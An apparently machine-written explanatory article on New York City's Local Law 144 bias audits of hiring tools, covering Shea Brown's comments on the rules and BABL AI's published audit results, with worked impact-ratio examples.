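# Shea Brown and BABL AI on New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools (Local Law 144)

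## What Local Law 144 requires, and who Shea Brown and BABL AI are

Local Law 144 of 2021 is a New York City law on software that scores, sorts or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected ombudsman, describes the law as a first in the nation. Shea Brown is the chief executive of BABL AI, a firm in Iowa City that audits algorithms. He sent the city comments while it was writing the law's rules, and his firm later performed audits under the law.

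### What an employer must do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. This is any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a score, classification or recommendation, and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters.

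Whether an employer needs an audit depends partly on the words "substantially assist". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that wrote the rules and enforces them, defined the phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors therefore doesn't need an audit. Commenters argued over this wording.

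The bias audit is "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". At a minimum, it must test the tool for disparate impact, meaning a markedly lower rate of favourable outcomes for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. The groups are the sex, race and ethnicity categories of the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). They do not include age or disability, so the audit need not measure how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

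The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit must use data from the tool's real use, which the rule calls historical data, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. In that case, the audit may use other data, which the rule calls test data, and the published summary must explain where the test data came from. Several employers may pool their historical data in one audit, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

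The employer must post that summary in the employment section of its website, or clearly link to it from there, and keep it up for six months after last using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios defined below, and the number of people whose sex or race was not recorded.

Employers must also notify candidates and employees who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. Employers can give it on a careers page, in a job posting, or by post or e-mail. When the city consulted on its first draft of the rules, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to the wait, noting that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a single fiscal year. The ten-day period,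 which was in the statute, remained in place.

The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require employers to offer one. In a comment on the rule's first draft, posted under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), Mike Fetzer asked why employers should explain how to request something they do not have to provide. The final rule kept both provisions.

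The law sets modest penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for thirty days would owe between $14,500 and $44,000. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so an employer with thousands of applicants could in principle owe much more. The city's lawyers can also go to court to compel compliance, and the law does not stop candidates from bringing their own suits.

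### From passage to enforcement

The Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned on 13 December. It was to take effect on 1 January 2023, which gave the department a little over a year to define a bias audit.

DCWP first heard from the public in June 2022, but only about fines. *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022) set penalty schedules for three unrelated laws, including Local Law 144, and took effect on 5 August. The department published the first draft of the substantive rules on 23 September 2022, about three months before employers were supposed to comply. It planned a hearing on the draft for 24 October but held it on 4 November.

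The law firm Crowell described the next steps in *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023). The department put off enforcement until 15 April 2023, then published a second draft on 23 December 2022 and held a hearing on it on 23 January 2023. The consultancy DCI reported on JD Supra that the second draft drew 175 pages of written comments, nearly as many as the first. The department published the final rule on 6 April 2023 and set enforcement to begin on 5 July, when the statute had been in effect for six months.

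### How the audit measures bias

The rule has one calculation for tools that select or classify people and another for tools that give scores. For the first kind, the auditor works out a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool moves forward ÷ people in the group who applied

Where the tool sorts people into classes, such as leadership styles, the top line becomes the number placed in the class, and the auditor repeats the sum for every class. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates a scoring rate:

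scoring rate = people in the group who score above the sample's median ÷ people in the group

Either rate then feeds the figure that employers publish:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this three times, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined (the intersectional analysis). To see why this last analysis matters, suppose 600 people apply for a job, all either Hispanic or white, and a résumé screener picks 268 for interview.

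| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 280 | 124 | 44.3% | 0.98 |
| Men | 320 | 144 | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 78 | 39.0% | 0.82 |
| White | 400 | 190 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic women | 80 | 24 | 30.0% | 0.60 |
| Hispanic men | 120 | 54 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White men | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.90 |

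Women as a whole are selected about as often as men, and Hispanic applicants somewhat less often than white applicants. Hispanic women are selected far less often than any other group, at a rate of 30% compared with 50% for white women. Looking at sex and ethnicity separately would not have shown this.

Suppose a tool gives ten candidates scores out of 100. The five men get 88, 81, 74, 66 and 52, and the five women get 90, 70, 63, 58 and 49. The median of all ten scores is 68. Three men and two women score above it, so the scoring rates are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. This ratio doesn't depend on the employer's own cutoff. If the employer interviews only the top three candidates, it selects two of the five men and one of the five women, and the ratio of those selection rates is 0.50.

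In a small group, one person's result can change the impact ratio a lot. In the department's example of a résumé screener, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this group does, but the summary must still include the group's size and rate and a justification for leaving it out.

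### The four-fifths rule, and the missing pass mark

In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is usually considered bad. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies have used since 1978. The rule treats a lower ratio as a first sign of adverse impact. In a comment on DCWP's first draft, Fred Oswald of Rice University showed that this rule of thumb can give odd results. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% break the rule although they differ by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it although they differ by 19 points. In the second case, the tool rejects 24% of one group and 5% of the other, so the first group's rejection rate is almost five times as high.

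New York adopted the impact ratio from the federal guidelines but not the threshold. No ratio, however low, puts an employer in breach of Local Law 144. The department's example of a scoring tool includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule attaches no consequence to it. Lam, Davidovic, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that a tool does not have to pass its audit for the employer to comply. The employer needs an audit less than a year old and a public summary of it.

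A bad result can still lead to claims under other laws. The law firm Cooley, in *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023), noted that the department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A claimant's lawyer would presumably cite a published ratio of 0.33.

The federal guidelines may not last much longer. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* for Courthouse News Service that on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel released an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The EEOC already planned to repeal them. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the repeal would not bind other agencies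 that use the guidelines. Most recently, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed repeal had gone to the White House for review.

Repeal would not undo the city's audits, because the formulas are in the city's own rule. A second federal proposal would affect the city's law more directly. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 report, and both the statute and the rule define their groups by the categories that employers must report on that form. If the form goes, the city will probably have to write its own list. That has not happened yet. The law firm Seyfarth stressed that the commission's 2–1 vote only opened a comment period.

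### Brown, BABL AI and ForHumanity

Brown came to auditing from astronomy. ForHumanity, a non-profit where he is a fellow, has a profile titled *Shea Brown* that lists a doctorate in astrophysics from the University of Minnesota, a post in the University of Iowa's physics and astronomy department, and his founding of BABL AI. The Org's *Shea Brown*, a business directory entry, gives the Iowa post as Associate Professor of Instruction. Two of Brown's co-authors at BABL AI, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, are also affiliated with the University of Iowa.

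BABL AI audits AI systems, advises companies that build or use them, and trains auditors. Its website has pages for New York bias audits and for European and international standards, and the firm sells a course leading to an AI auditor certification. The site also carries a notice by Recker (2023), *BABL AI CEO Dr. Shea Brown talks with CFO.com*, about an interview in which Brown explained the New York law to finance executives two months before enforcement began. Lam and colleagues date the firm's first audits under the law to 2022, before the city had final rules.

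BABL AI stands to earn more when governments make audits compulsory. Brown and his co-authors acknowledge in their paper's ethics statement that wide adoption of audits "is a business interest" of theirs. This doesn't make his arguments about the law wrong, but his requests to the city need to be read with that interest in mind, because broader audits mean more work for auditors.

ForHumanity, the non-profit that lists Brown as its fellow for bias and audit, writes audit criteria, certification schemes and courses for auditors. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, told the city in 2022 that it had more than a thousand volunteer contributors from over seventy countries. Carrier wanted bias auditing to follow the model of financial accounting, with trained and certified auditors, comparable to certified public accountants, working to rules that an outside body had written and the city had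 approved. He also proposed a code of ethics and an institution to enforce independence and prevent collusion. He offered all of this to the city free of charge. He warned that without it, nobody would agree on what a "bias audit" was, and most employers would do the minimum.

Brown was involved in this programme from the start. He, Carrier, the AI ethics consultant Merve Hickok and six others wrote ForHumanity's 2021 document on the law, *New York City Local Law 144: Bias Audits for Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The department took its first comments in June 2022, on the penalty schedule. Three of the five comments it received online came from Brown, Carrier and Hickok.

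## What Brown asked the city to change in the rules, and what it adopted

The June 2022 consultation was about fines, but Brown used it to ask what the law required. In *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), he told the department that employers who wanted to comply could not tell who counted as an independent auditor, or how to test for bias when they had no record of their applicants' race. BABL AI reported that he also testified at the hearing. He wrote again on 23 October 2022, a month after the city published its first draft of the rules, and on 23 January 2023, the day of the hearing on the second draft. By then he was satisfied with the rules on independence but much more worried about which tools the rules covered.

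### Who may carry out the audit

The statute called for an independent auditor but did not define independence. Brown asked whether a company's own audit department would qualify, and whether one firm could sell a client both advice and an audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, already had rules on this for financial auditors.

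The Act covers the auditors of publicly traded companies. While an accounting firm audits such a company, it may not keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audits, or act as its manager, investment adviser or lawyer. Otherwise the firm might check its own work, or soften its opinion to protect a larger contract. The audit committee of the company's board must approve tax advice and other permitted services in advance. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

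The city's first draft, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), required only that the auditor not be "involved in using or developing" the tool. In the draft's example of a résumé screener, the vendor audited its own product. In *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, Brown (2022) objected that a company could give the audit to staff who answered to the same managers as the developers. He also found "developing" ambiguous, because the draft left unclear whether the term covered companies that monitor a tool after its release and send data back to the vendor, which uses it to improve the tool. He asked the department to follow a precedent such as Sarbanes-Oxley or to clarify "using" and "developing".

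The department's second draft, another *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), added the bans on employment and financial interests that are now in the rule. In the revised example, the vendor gave its data to an independent auditor. Brown (2023) welcomed the tighter requirements in another letter, *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*.

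ADP, which sells payroll and personnel services, wanted the old definition back. At the hearing transcribed in *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), its chief privacy officer, Jason Albert, argued that employees who had not worked on a tool were often best placed to audit it, because they knew the company's systems and the outside audit industry was still young. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same request in a letter that the city published in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The Chamber correctly noted that outside auditors had no universal standards or certification. But a company's own staff had none either, and they had a reason not to embarrass their employer.

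Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity told the hearing that the second draft was much closer to true independence but did not go "quite far enough". He wanted the city to adopt the definitions used under Sarbanes-Oxley by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the board that oversees company auditors. In his written comment he warned that a definition the city wrote itself would expose the law to legal challenge.

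The final rule kept the second draft's definition, which rules out internal auditors but does not address selling advice and audits to the same client. A "financial interest" in a company usually means a stake such as shares, and it can hardly include fees, since every paid auditor earns them. A firm that advised a vendor on preparing for an audit could therefore probably perform the audit too, unless the advice amounted to helping develop the tool. The department never defined "developing". Brown's demand for outside auditors suited BABL AI's business, but a full Sarbanes-Oxley model would have restricted that business, because the firm sells both advice and audits.

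In June, Brown also asked whether an auditor had to run the bias tests itself or could, as BABL AI does, verify tests the company had already run. The final rule does not settle this either.

### Missing records and new tools

Auditors need applicants' demographic data to calculate selection rates for groups such as Black women, but Brown told the department that employers and vendors often had very little of it, partly because of privacy and regulatory concerns. He asked the department to let auditors use proxies and imputation (filling in missing values with estimates), provided they rigorously quantified and justified the statistical limits of these methods. An auditor might, for example, estimate an applicant's race from a surname and home address.

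Those limits can be serious, because errors in estimating race can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. If the groups are the same size and the auditor's estimates misclassify a fifth of each group as the other, the measured rates become 46% and 34%, and the ratio rises to 0.74.

The first draft's examples all used historical data, but Brown pointed out in October that some tools score applicants on how they play a game or on recordings of their interview answers. Employers may have no such data until the tool is in use. He asked whether developers could use synthetic data, or training data they had set aside for testing. If so, he wanted requirements for handling data that did not resemble the tool's real candidates.

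Seyfarth Shaw's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) described how an employer could be unable to audit its tool because it lacked demographic records, and unable to collect those records because it could not use the tool without an audit.

The second draft allowed audits to use test data, which it defined as any audit data that was not historical. Retrain.ai, a vendor of recruitment software, complained that this definition was too vague to prevent audits based on unsuitable data. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked whether simulated data would qualify. The final rule kept the definition and added examples. In one, an employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. In another, an employment agency may use it because it has only six months of records, too few for a statistically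 significant audit.

DCWP answered more of these questions in an FAQ dated 29 June 2023, six days before enforcement began. It prohibited imputed or inferred demographic data. It set no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility", and no threshold for statistical significance. The law firm Littler interpreted the FAQ to mean that businesses should rely on their auditors' advice about synthetic data.

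The rules therefore appear to let auditors invent applicants but not estimate the race of real ones. The ban on estimates avoids the kind of error in the example above, but it may push employers towards test data that is less informative about their own applicants. The city allowed test data, as Brown had asked, but did not adopt the quality requirements he wanted for it.

Brown also doubted that a vendor's audit could replace an employer's. Vendors often customise their tools for large clients, so the version an employer uses may behave differently from the one the vendor tested. In January he was pleased that the second draft had "limited the generalizability of audit results". He presumably meant the condition that an employer contribute its own data to a shared audit. Albert welcomed shared audits because they would save small businesses the expense of separate ones.

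The condition is weaker than it looks because the draft did not specify how the auditor should use each employer's data, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights group, noted in its January comment. An employer that supplies 200 of the 20,000 records in a shared audit could have a very low impact ratio of its own without noticeably changing the published one. The final rule did not fix this, and the FAQ confirmed that the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job.

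### Combined groups and applicant numbers

The first draft's tables gave results for combinations of sex and race, but its text did not clearly require them. The draft also described the calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, under which employers do not usually combine sex and race. Brown praised the tables and asked the department to say whether the combined results were required. He warned that many developers had tested their tools against the four-fifths rule without checking the combinations.

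The US Chamber objected that applicants state their sex and ethnicity separately, so employers typically have no data on the combinations. But an auditor who has both answers for each applicant can combine them. The second draft made the combined results mandatory, and the final rule kept the requirement.

The second draft also replaced a comparison of groups' average scores with the scoring rate. Brown had not asked for this change. Seyfarth had criticised the averages because they did not show how widely scores varied, and TruEra, which makes software for testing AI models, had recommended the new measure.

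In January Brown noticed that the draft's example of a scoring tool gave rates and ratios without the number of applicants, which readers need to judge how reliable a ratio is. CDT asked for these numbers too. The final rule requires employers to publish them for every group, and DCWP added them to its example. In that example, the impact ratio of 0.67 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women is based on four people, two of whom scored above the median. If a third had scored above it, the ratio would have been 1.00. The group makes up 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor could not have left it out under the exemption for groups below 2%. In its review of the final rule on JD Supra, DCI advised caution with ratios from samples this small.

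### Bias that an impact ratio can miss

Brown thought that even accurate ratios were too narrow a measure. In his October letter, he wrote that biased outcomes often came from how an employer configured a tool or how recruiters interpreted its scores. An employer could therefore discriminate with a tool that had good audit results.

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, showed in its January comment that two hiring steps can each pass the four-fifths rule but fail it together. If a tool and the recruiters who make the next decision each have an impact ratio of 0.81, their combined ratio is about 0.66.

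Some of this bias would show up in an audit. If the auditor uses one employer's records and counts the applicants who moved forward, the selection rates will reflect that employer's cutoff. An audit of scores won't reflect it, because it only counts people who scored above the median. Credo AI proposed also calculating the ratio at the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, since employers usually pick from the top of the list, but the department kept only the median.

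Brown's own proposal was to include "some minimal elements" of a risk assessment in every audit. A risk assessment reviews how an employer sets up and uses a tool and whom it could harm. It might find, for example, that recruiters were rejecting everyone with a score of 60 when the vendor meant 60 to be average. But it would depend more on the auditor's judgement than a ratio does, and the results would be harder to compare between employers.

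Neither the second draft nor the final rule included a risk assessment, and Brown did not repeat the request in January. The rule does let auditors do more than it requires. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted audits to check whether the tools worked. She said at the hearing that Crystal, a personality-testing tool, often gave different profiles for the same résumé when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text. The city did not adopt this check either, so a tool that scored applicants at random would probably do very well in a bias audit covering many applicants.

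### Which tools the rules cover

Brown spent most of his testimony on scope. The first draft defined "substantially assist or replace" by the same three conditions as the final rule (sole reliance, greatest weight or overruling), except that the third read "overrule or modify". In October, Brown asked for a "recalibrated" definition. The second draft narrowed the definition by deleting "or modify".

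His example was a personality score. Suppose a video-interview tool gives an applicant 35 out of 100 for conscientiousness, and the recruiter sees the score beside the applicant's résumé and skills test result. The employer is then not relying on the score alone. It has set no weights, so it can argue that the score counts for no more than anything else. The recruiter makes the decision, so the employer can argue that the score does not overrule anyone. It can then claim that it needs no audit, even if the recruiter has 500 applications to get through and rarely opens the résumé of anyone who scored below 50. Under the first draft, a score that moved an applicant down the recruiter's list might have counted as modifying a conclusion.

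Brown told the department that, in his experience, it was "extremely" rare for a tool to meet any of the three conditions. In January he asked it to delete all three conditions, reasoning that employers buy these tools because they expect substantial help from them.

The condition about weights also produced odd results. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022) that a tool with 40% of the weight in a decision could escape the audit if an interview also had 40%, while a tool with 15% would need one if the other 85% were spread over ten factors with 8.5% each. An employer could also use several tools and weight them equally, so that none of them needed an audit.

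Seven of the ten speakers at the January hearing wanted the law to cover more tools. One was Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for it. She said that people always play some part in hiring, so a strict reading of the definition would let employers evade the law.

Businesses also argued for a narrow definition. Seyfarth argued that employers could not tell which computer processes the law covered, and that covering every recruitment tool would impose "crippling costs" and drive employers back to manual work. It wanted the city to specify the covered processes, and asked about background checks and searches of résumé databases. ADP supported the three conditions because they excluded tools that played only a supplementary part in a decision. The US Chamber wanted to keep only the condition about relying on the output alone.

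The department left the definition unchanged in the final rule. It confirmed in its FAQ that employers need no audit to search a résumé bank or contact people who have not applied, which was one of the clarifications employers wanted.

If the city had deleted the conditions, as Brown proposed, employers would have had to guess what "substantially" meant while facing daily fines. CDT had suggested a middle course of covering any tool whose output was "an important or significant factor" in the decision. That would have given employers some guidance and would probably have covered the personality score. The city's version depends on weights that, according to Credo AI, very few organisations measure.

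Brown had more success with the definition of machine learning and the related techniques. The second draft covered a tool only if it made a prediction or classification, a computer at least partly chose the inputs, their weights and other parameters, and the developer refined these "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". In cross-validation, a developer repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Nathan Mondragon of HireVue, a video-interview company, told the hearing that cross-validation was good practice but optional, so vendors could avoid the law by leaving it out. To escape the law, they would also have had to avoid using separate training and testing data, but the draft still gave them a reason to develop their tools less carefully.

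Brown wanted the whole definition removed, because simple algorithms can discriminate too. A vendor might write a formula that adds ten points for a degree and subtracts five for each year out of work. That formula could disadvantage women who took time off to raise children, even though no computer chose the weights.

The final rule dropped the condition about cross-validation and testing data but kept the other two. It closed the gap that HireVue had identified but still did not cover the simple formula.

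### Requests and outcomes

The table compares Brown's main requests with the last two versions of the rule. A match does not show that his letters caused a change, because CDT also asked for auditors without conflicts of interest and for applicant numbers, Seyfarth asked for test data, and HireVue objected to the cross-validation condition.

| Brown's request | Second draft, December 2022 | Final rule, April 2023 |
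|---|---|---|
| Exclude internal auditors with conflicts of interest | Adopted | Kept |
| Clarify whether one firm may sell a client both advice and audits | No provision | No provision |
| Allow proxies and imputed demographics | No provision | No provision; the June 2023 FAQ prohibits imputed and inferred data |
| Allow synthetic or other offline data when records are missing | Test data allowed if historical data is insufficient | Kept, with examples |
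| Set requirements for unrepresentative test data | None, but the summary must explain the data's source | Unchanged |
| State whether combined results for sex and race are compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Publish applicant numbers for scoring tools | Not required | Required |
| Include elements of a risk assessment | Not included | Not included |
| Broaden, and later delete, the definition of "substantially assist or replace" | Narrowed by deleting "or modify" | Unchanged |
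| Delete the definition of machine learning and related techniques | Three conditions | Two conditions |

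## How BABL AI audits hiring tools, and what its published reports show

The city's rules specify which ratios an audit must contain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. BABL AI uses a method it calls the criterion audit, in which an auditor judges a company's evidence against a published list of pass-or-fail criteria. Lam and colleagues, including Brown, modelled the method on financial auditing.

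### The criterion audit

The audit has five steps. The auditor first scopes the tool, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how it works and whether the company has tested it for bias. The company then submits documents, and the auditor forms an initial opinion on whether they satisfy the criteria. Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by checking communication logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, and finally certifies the outcome.

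The criteria cover disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, though the law requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two because they doubt that a company can analyse bias rigorously if nobody there is responsible for it or has considered how it might arise. BABL AI's audits therefore include the risk assessment that Brown had failed to get into the city's rules.

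One governance criterion requires the person or committee responsible for bias to have real influence over changes to the product. Another requires the company to justify any impact ratio below 0.8. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) for Eightfold AI, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, defines a justification as a compelling reason that "carries normative force", so explaining the ratio is not enough. For example, a company that traced a low ratio for women to a penalty for career breaks would also have to argue that the penalty was acceptable.

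The three parts are supposed to inform each other. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a risk assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should then ask whether the impact ratios account for this. BABL AI's public reports do not list the risks that companies identified, so readers cannot tell whether its auditors asked such questions.

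### The Eightfold audits

Eightfold AI's Matching Model scores how well each candidate's skills and experience fit a job, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. BABL AI audited the model in 2023 and again for its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025). Eightfold posted the latest audit results in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). The model passed all three parts of the audit each time.

| | 2023 audit | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
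|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | Jan 2021 – Dec 2022 | Jan 2023 – Dec 2024 | Jan 2024 – Dec 2025 |
| Who ran the tests | TruEra | Eightfold | Eightfold |
| Records with sex known | 16.2 million | 21.5 million | 23.8 million |
| Records with sex unknown | Not given | 53.2 million | 75.0 million |
| Records with race or ethnicity known | 10.6 million | 16.2 million | 15.5 million |
| Records with race or ethnicity unknown | Not given | 60.3 million | 85.6 million |
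| Scoring rate, women | 50.8% | 62.4% | 62.8% |
| Scoring rate, men | 51.4% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.830 (white women) | 0.907 (Asian women) | 0.880 (Asian women) |

In 2023, Black women had the highest scoring rate, 0.724. White women had a rate of 0.601, or 0.830 of the highest rate, which was the lowest ratio that year. In 2026, Hispanic women had the highest rate, 70.5%, and Asian women the lowest, 62.1%. No group's rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's rate in any of the three audits.

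Chance is not a serious concern with samples this large, since white women alone submitted over 1.4 million applications in 2023. The bigger concerns are which candidates the ratios leave out and how Eightfold counted the rest.

The 2026 ratios leave out most candidates, covering about a quarter of records by sex and 15% by race or ethnicity. This does not make them wrong for the candidates they cover. If whether candidates answered the demographic questions is unrelated to their scores, the ratios for all candidates would be about the same. Otherwise, the published ratios could hide a large disparity. Suppose that, among candidates who did not state their sex, 40% of women and 57% of men reached the median. The rates for all candidates would then be about 46% for women and 58% for men, and the impact ratio for women would be 0.79, although women have the higher rate in the published table.

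Nothing in the audits points to a gap that large, but the 2023 tables suggest that disclosure and scores are related. Sex and race were both known for about 10.0 million applications, and 65% of those scored above the median. The rate for all 16.2 million applications with a known sex was 51%. If TruEra used the same median for both tables, only about 28% of the 6.2 million applications with a known sex but no known race scored above it. This is an inference from the published totals, and BABL AI does not discuss it. The difference may exist because the employers who didn't ask about race were hiring for different jobs.

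BABL AI's 2023 report omits the number of applications that lacked demographic data, although the final rule requires it. The report defined the audited dataset as only applications with a declared sex or race. The later audits fixed this. Eightfold could also publish the scoring rate for candidates whose sex or race is unknown, which would show whether it differs from the rate for other candidates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine similar disclosures, none of which requires an institution to collect more demographic data.

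### Too many candidates above the median

The city defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the sample's median. At most half of a sample can score above its median, so the groups' rates can't all exceed 50%. But in 2026 every group's rate was above 60%, and in 2023 the rates for both sexes were above 50%.

In 2026 Eightfold AI counted candidates who scored "at or above" the median of the full population. The model has only eleven possible scores, so many candidates probably scored exactly at the median. The full population may include candidates with no demographic data. If those candidates tend to score lower, they lower the median and raise everyone else's rates.

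BABL AI's 2023 and 2025 reports use the word "above" and don't explain the high rates. Ties or a wider population would also account for them, but this is again an inference. The audit of Gem, whose software ranks résumés, gives some support to the explanation based on ties. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) reports that Gem's tool gives scores from 0 to 100% and that about 49% of its applicants scored above the median. Scoring on that scale should produce fewer ties.

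Counting ties can raise or lower the impact ratio. Suppose the median score is 3. Of 100 women, 45 score higher and 20 score exactly 3. Of 100 men, 35 score higher and 30 score exactly 3. Under the rule's definition, the rates are 45% and 35%, and the impact ratio for men is 0.78. If ties count, both rates are 65% and the ratio is 1.00. Eightfold has not published the number of ties, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratios the rule requires.

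### Other tools, and one ratio below 0.8

BABL AI has audited quite different kinds of tools. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) for pymetrics, now part of Harver, covers a set of 12 games that compare applicants with an employer's top performers. A newer audit of the same product accompanies pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. Both audits and the audit of Gem's tool used records of real applicants, and none of their published ratios was below 0.8.

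HackerRank, which sells tests for programmers, has a tool that takes webcam pictures during a test and flags possible cheating, for example when the candidate's face is missing. HackerRank had no demographic data for the tool. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) reports that the company tested it on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs. The published table gives every group a selection rate of 100% and therefore a ratio of 1.00. FairFace's photographs were chosen because they show faces, so they are an easy test for a tool that looks for missing faces and reveal little about candidates sitting in bad light at home. FairFace also had no categories for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. BABL AI warned readers that the data was limited in quantity and quality, but passed the tool.

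Eightfold's AI Interviewer uses one language model to question candidates aloud and another to score the transcript. Eightfold had enough real records to compare candidates by sex, but not by race. For BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), Eightfold had a language model play the candidates, with personas such as "anxious" and "evasive" and with names generated for each racial group. The ratios for race and for combinations of race and sex come entirely from these simulated interviews.

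This audit shows why the requirements Brown wanted for unrepresentative test data would have been useful. Only names distinguished the racial groups, so the test could not show whether the tool misunderstood some accents more than others. BABL AI pointed out that the test relied on names alone and warned that real interviews might differ, but it did not modify its opinion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that building test data in different ways can lead to very different audit outcomes.

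The interviewer's audit also covered age. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026) presents this as going beyond the law. Candidates over 40 had the higher scoring rate, and the ratio for younger candidates was 0.902. Only 121 of the 2,880 candidates were over 40, and Eightfold inferred their ages. DCWP's ban on inferred demographic data probably does not apply here, because the law does not require results for age.

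The only published ratio below 0.8 is 0.750, for men of two or more races, in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the Harver Platform, which scores applicants on personality, ability and job skills. The tool still passed the audit. It recommended six of the eight men in this group, and one more recommendation would have raised the ratio to 0.875. BABL AI's criteria required Harver to justify the ratio, but the public summary does not include the justification. The small size of the group would be a reasonable justification. Good results for groups this small, such as the ratio of 1.000 for the eight Asian men, call for the same caution.

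| Tool | Date of audit | Data | Lowest ratio by sex, race or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics games | June 2023 | 448,513 applicants of known sex | 0.871 (Asian women) |
| HackerRank Image Analysis | July 2024 | Public photographs | 1.000 |
| Gem AI Ranking | November 2024 | 11,849 applicants of known sex | 0.834 (Black men) |
| pymetrics games | July 2025 | 283,256 applicants of known sex | 0.914 (Asian applicants) |
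| Harver Platform | November 2025 | 282 applicants of known sex | 0.750 (men of two or more races) |
| Eightfold AI Interviewer | June 2026 | 1,645 candidates of known sex, 1,666 synthetic interviews | 0.939 (Native American men, Pacific Islander women) |

BABL AI is one of the larger auditors in this market. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they knew of as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The website AI Audits USA, citing a 2025 academic study, attributes about 16% of published reports to BABL AI and about 20% each to Holistic AI and DCI Consulting. The study is probably the one by Gerchick and colleagues, because 7 of 44 reports would be 15.9% and 9 would be 20.5%. These shares don't measure how many employers rely on each auditor, since many employers can use the same report. For example, NetApp posted the report on Eightfold,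 and Paramount posted the one on pymetrics.

### Checking tests that the company ran

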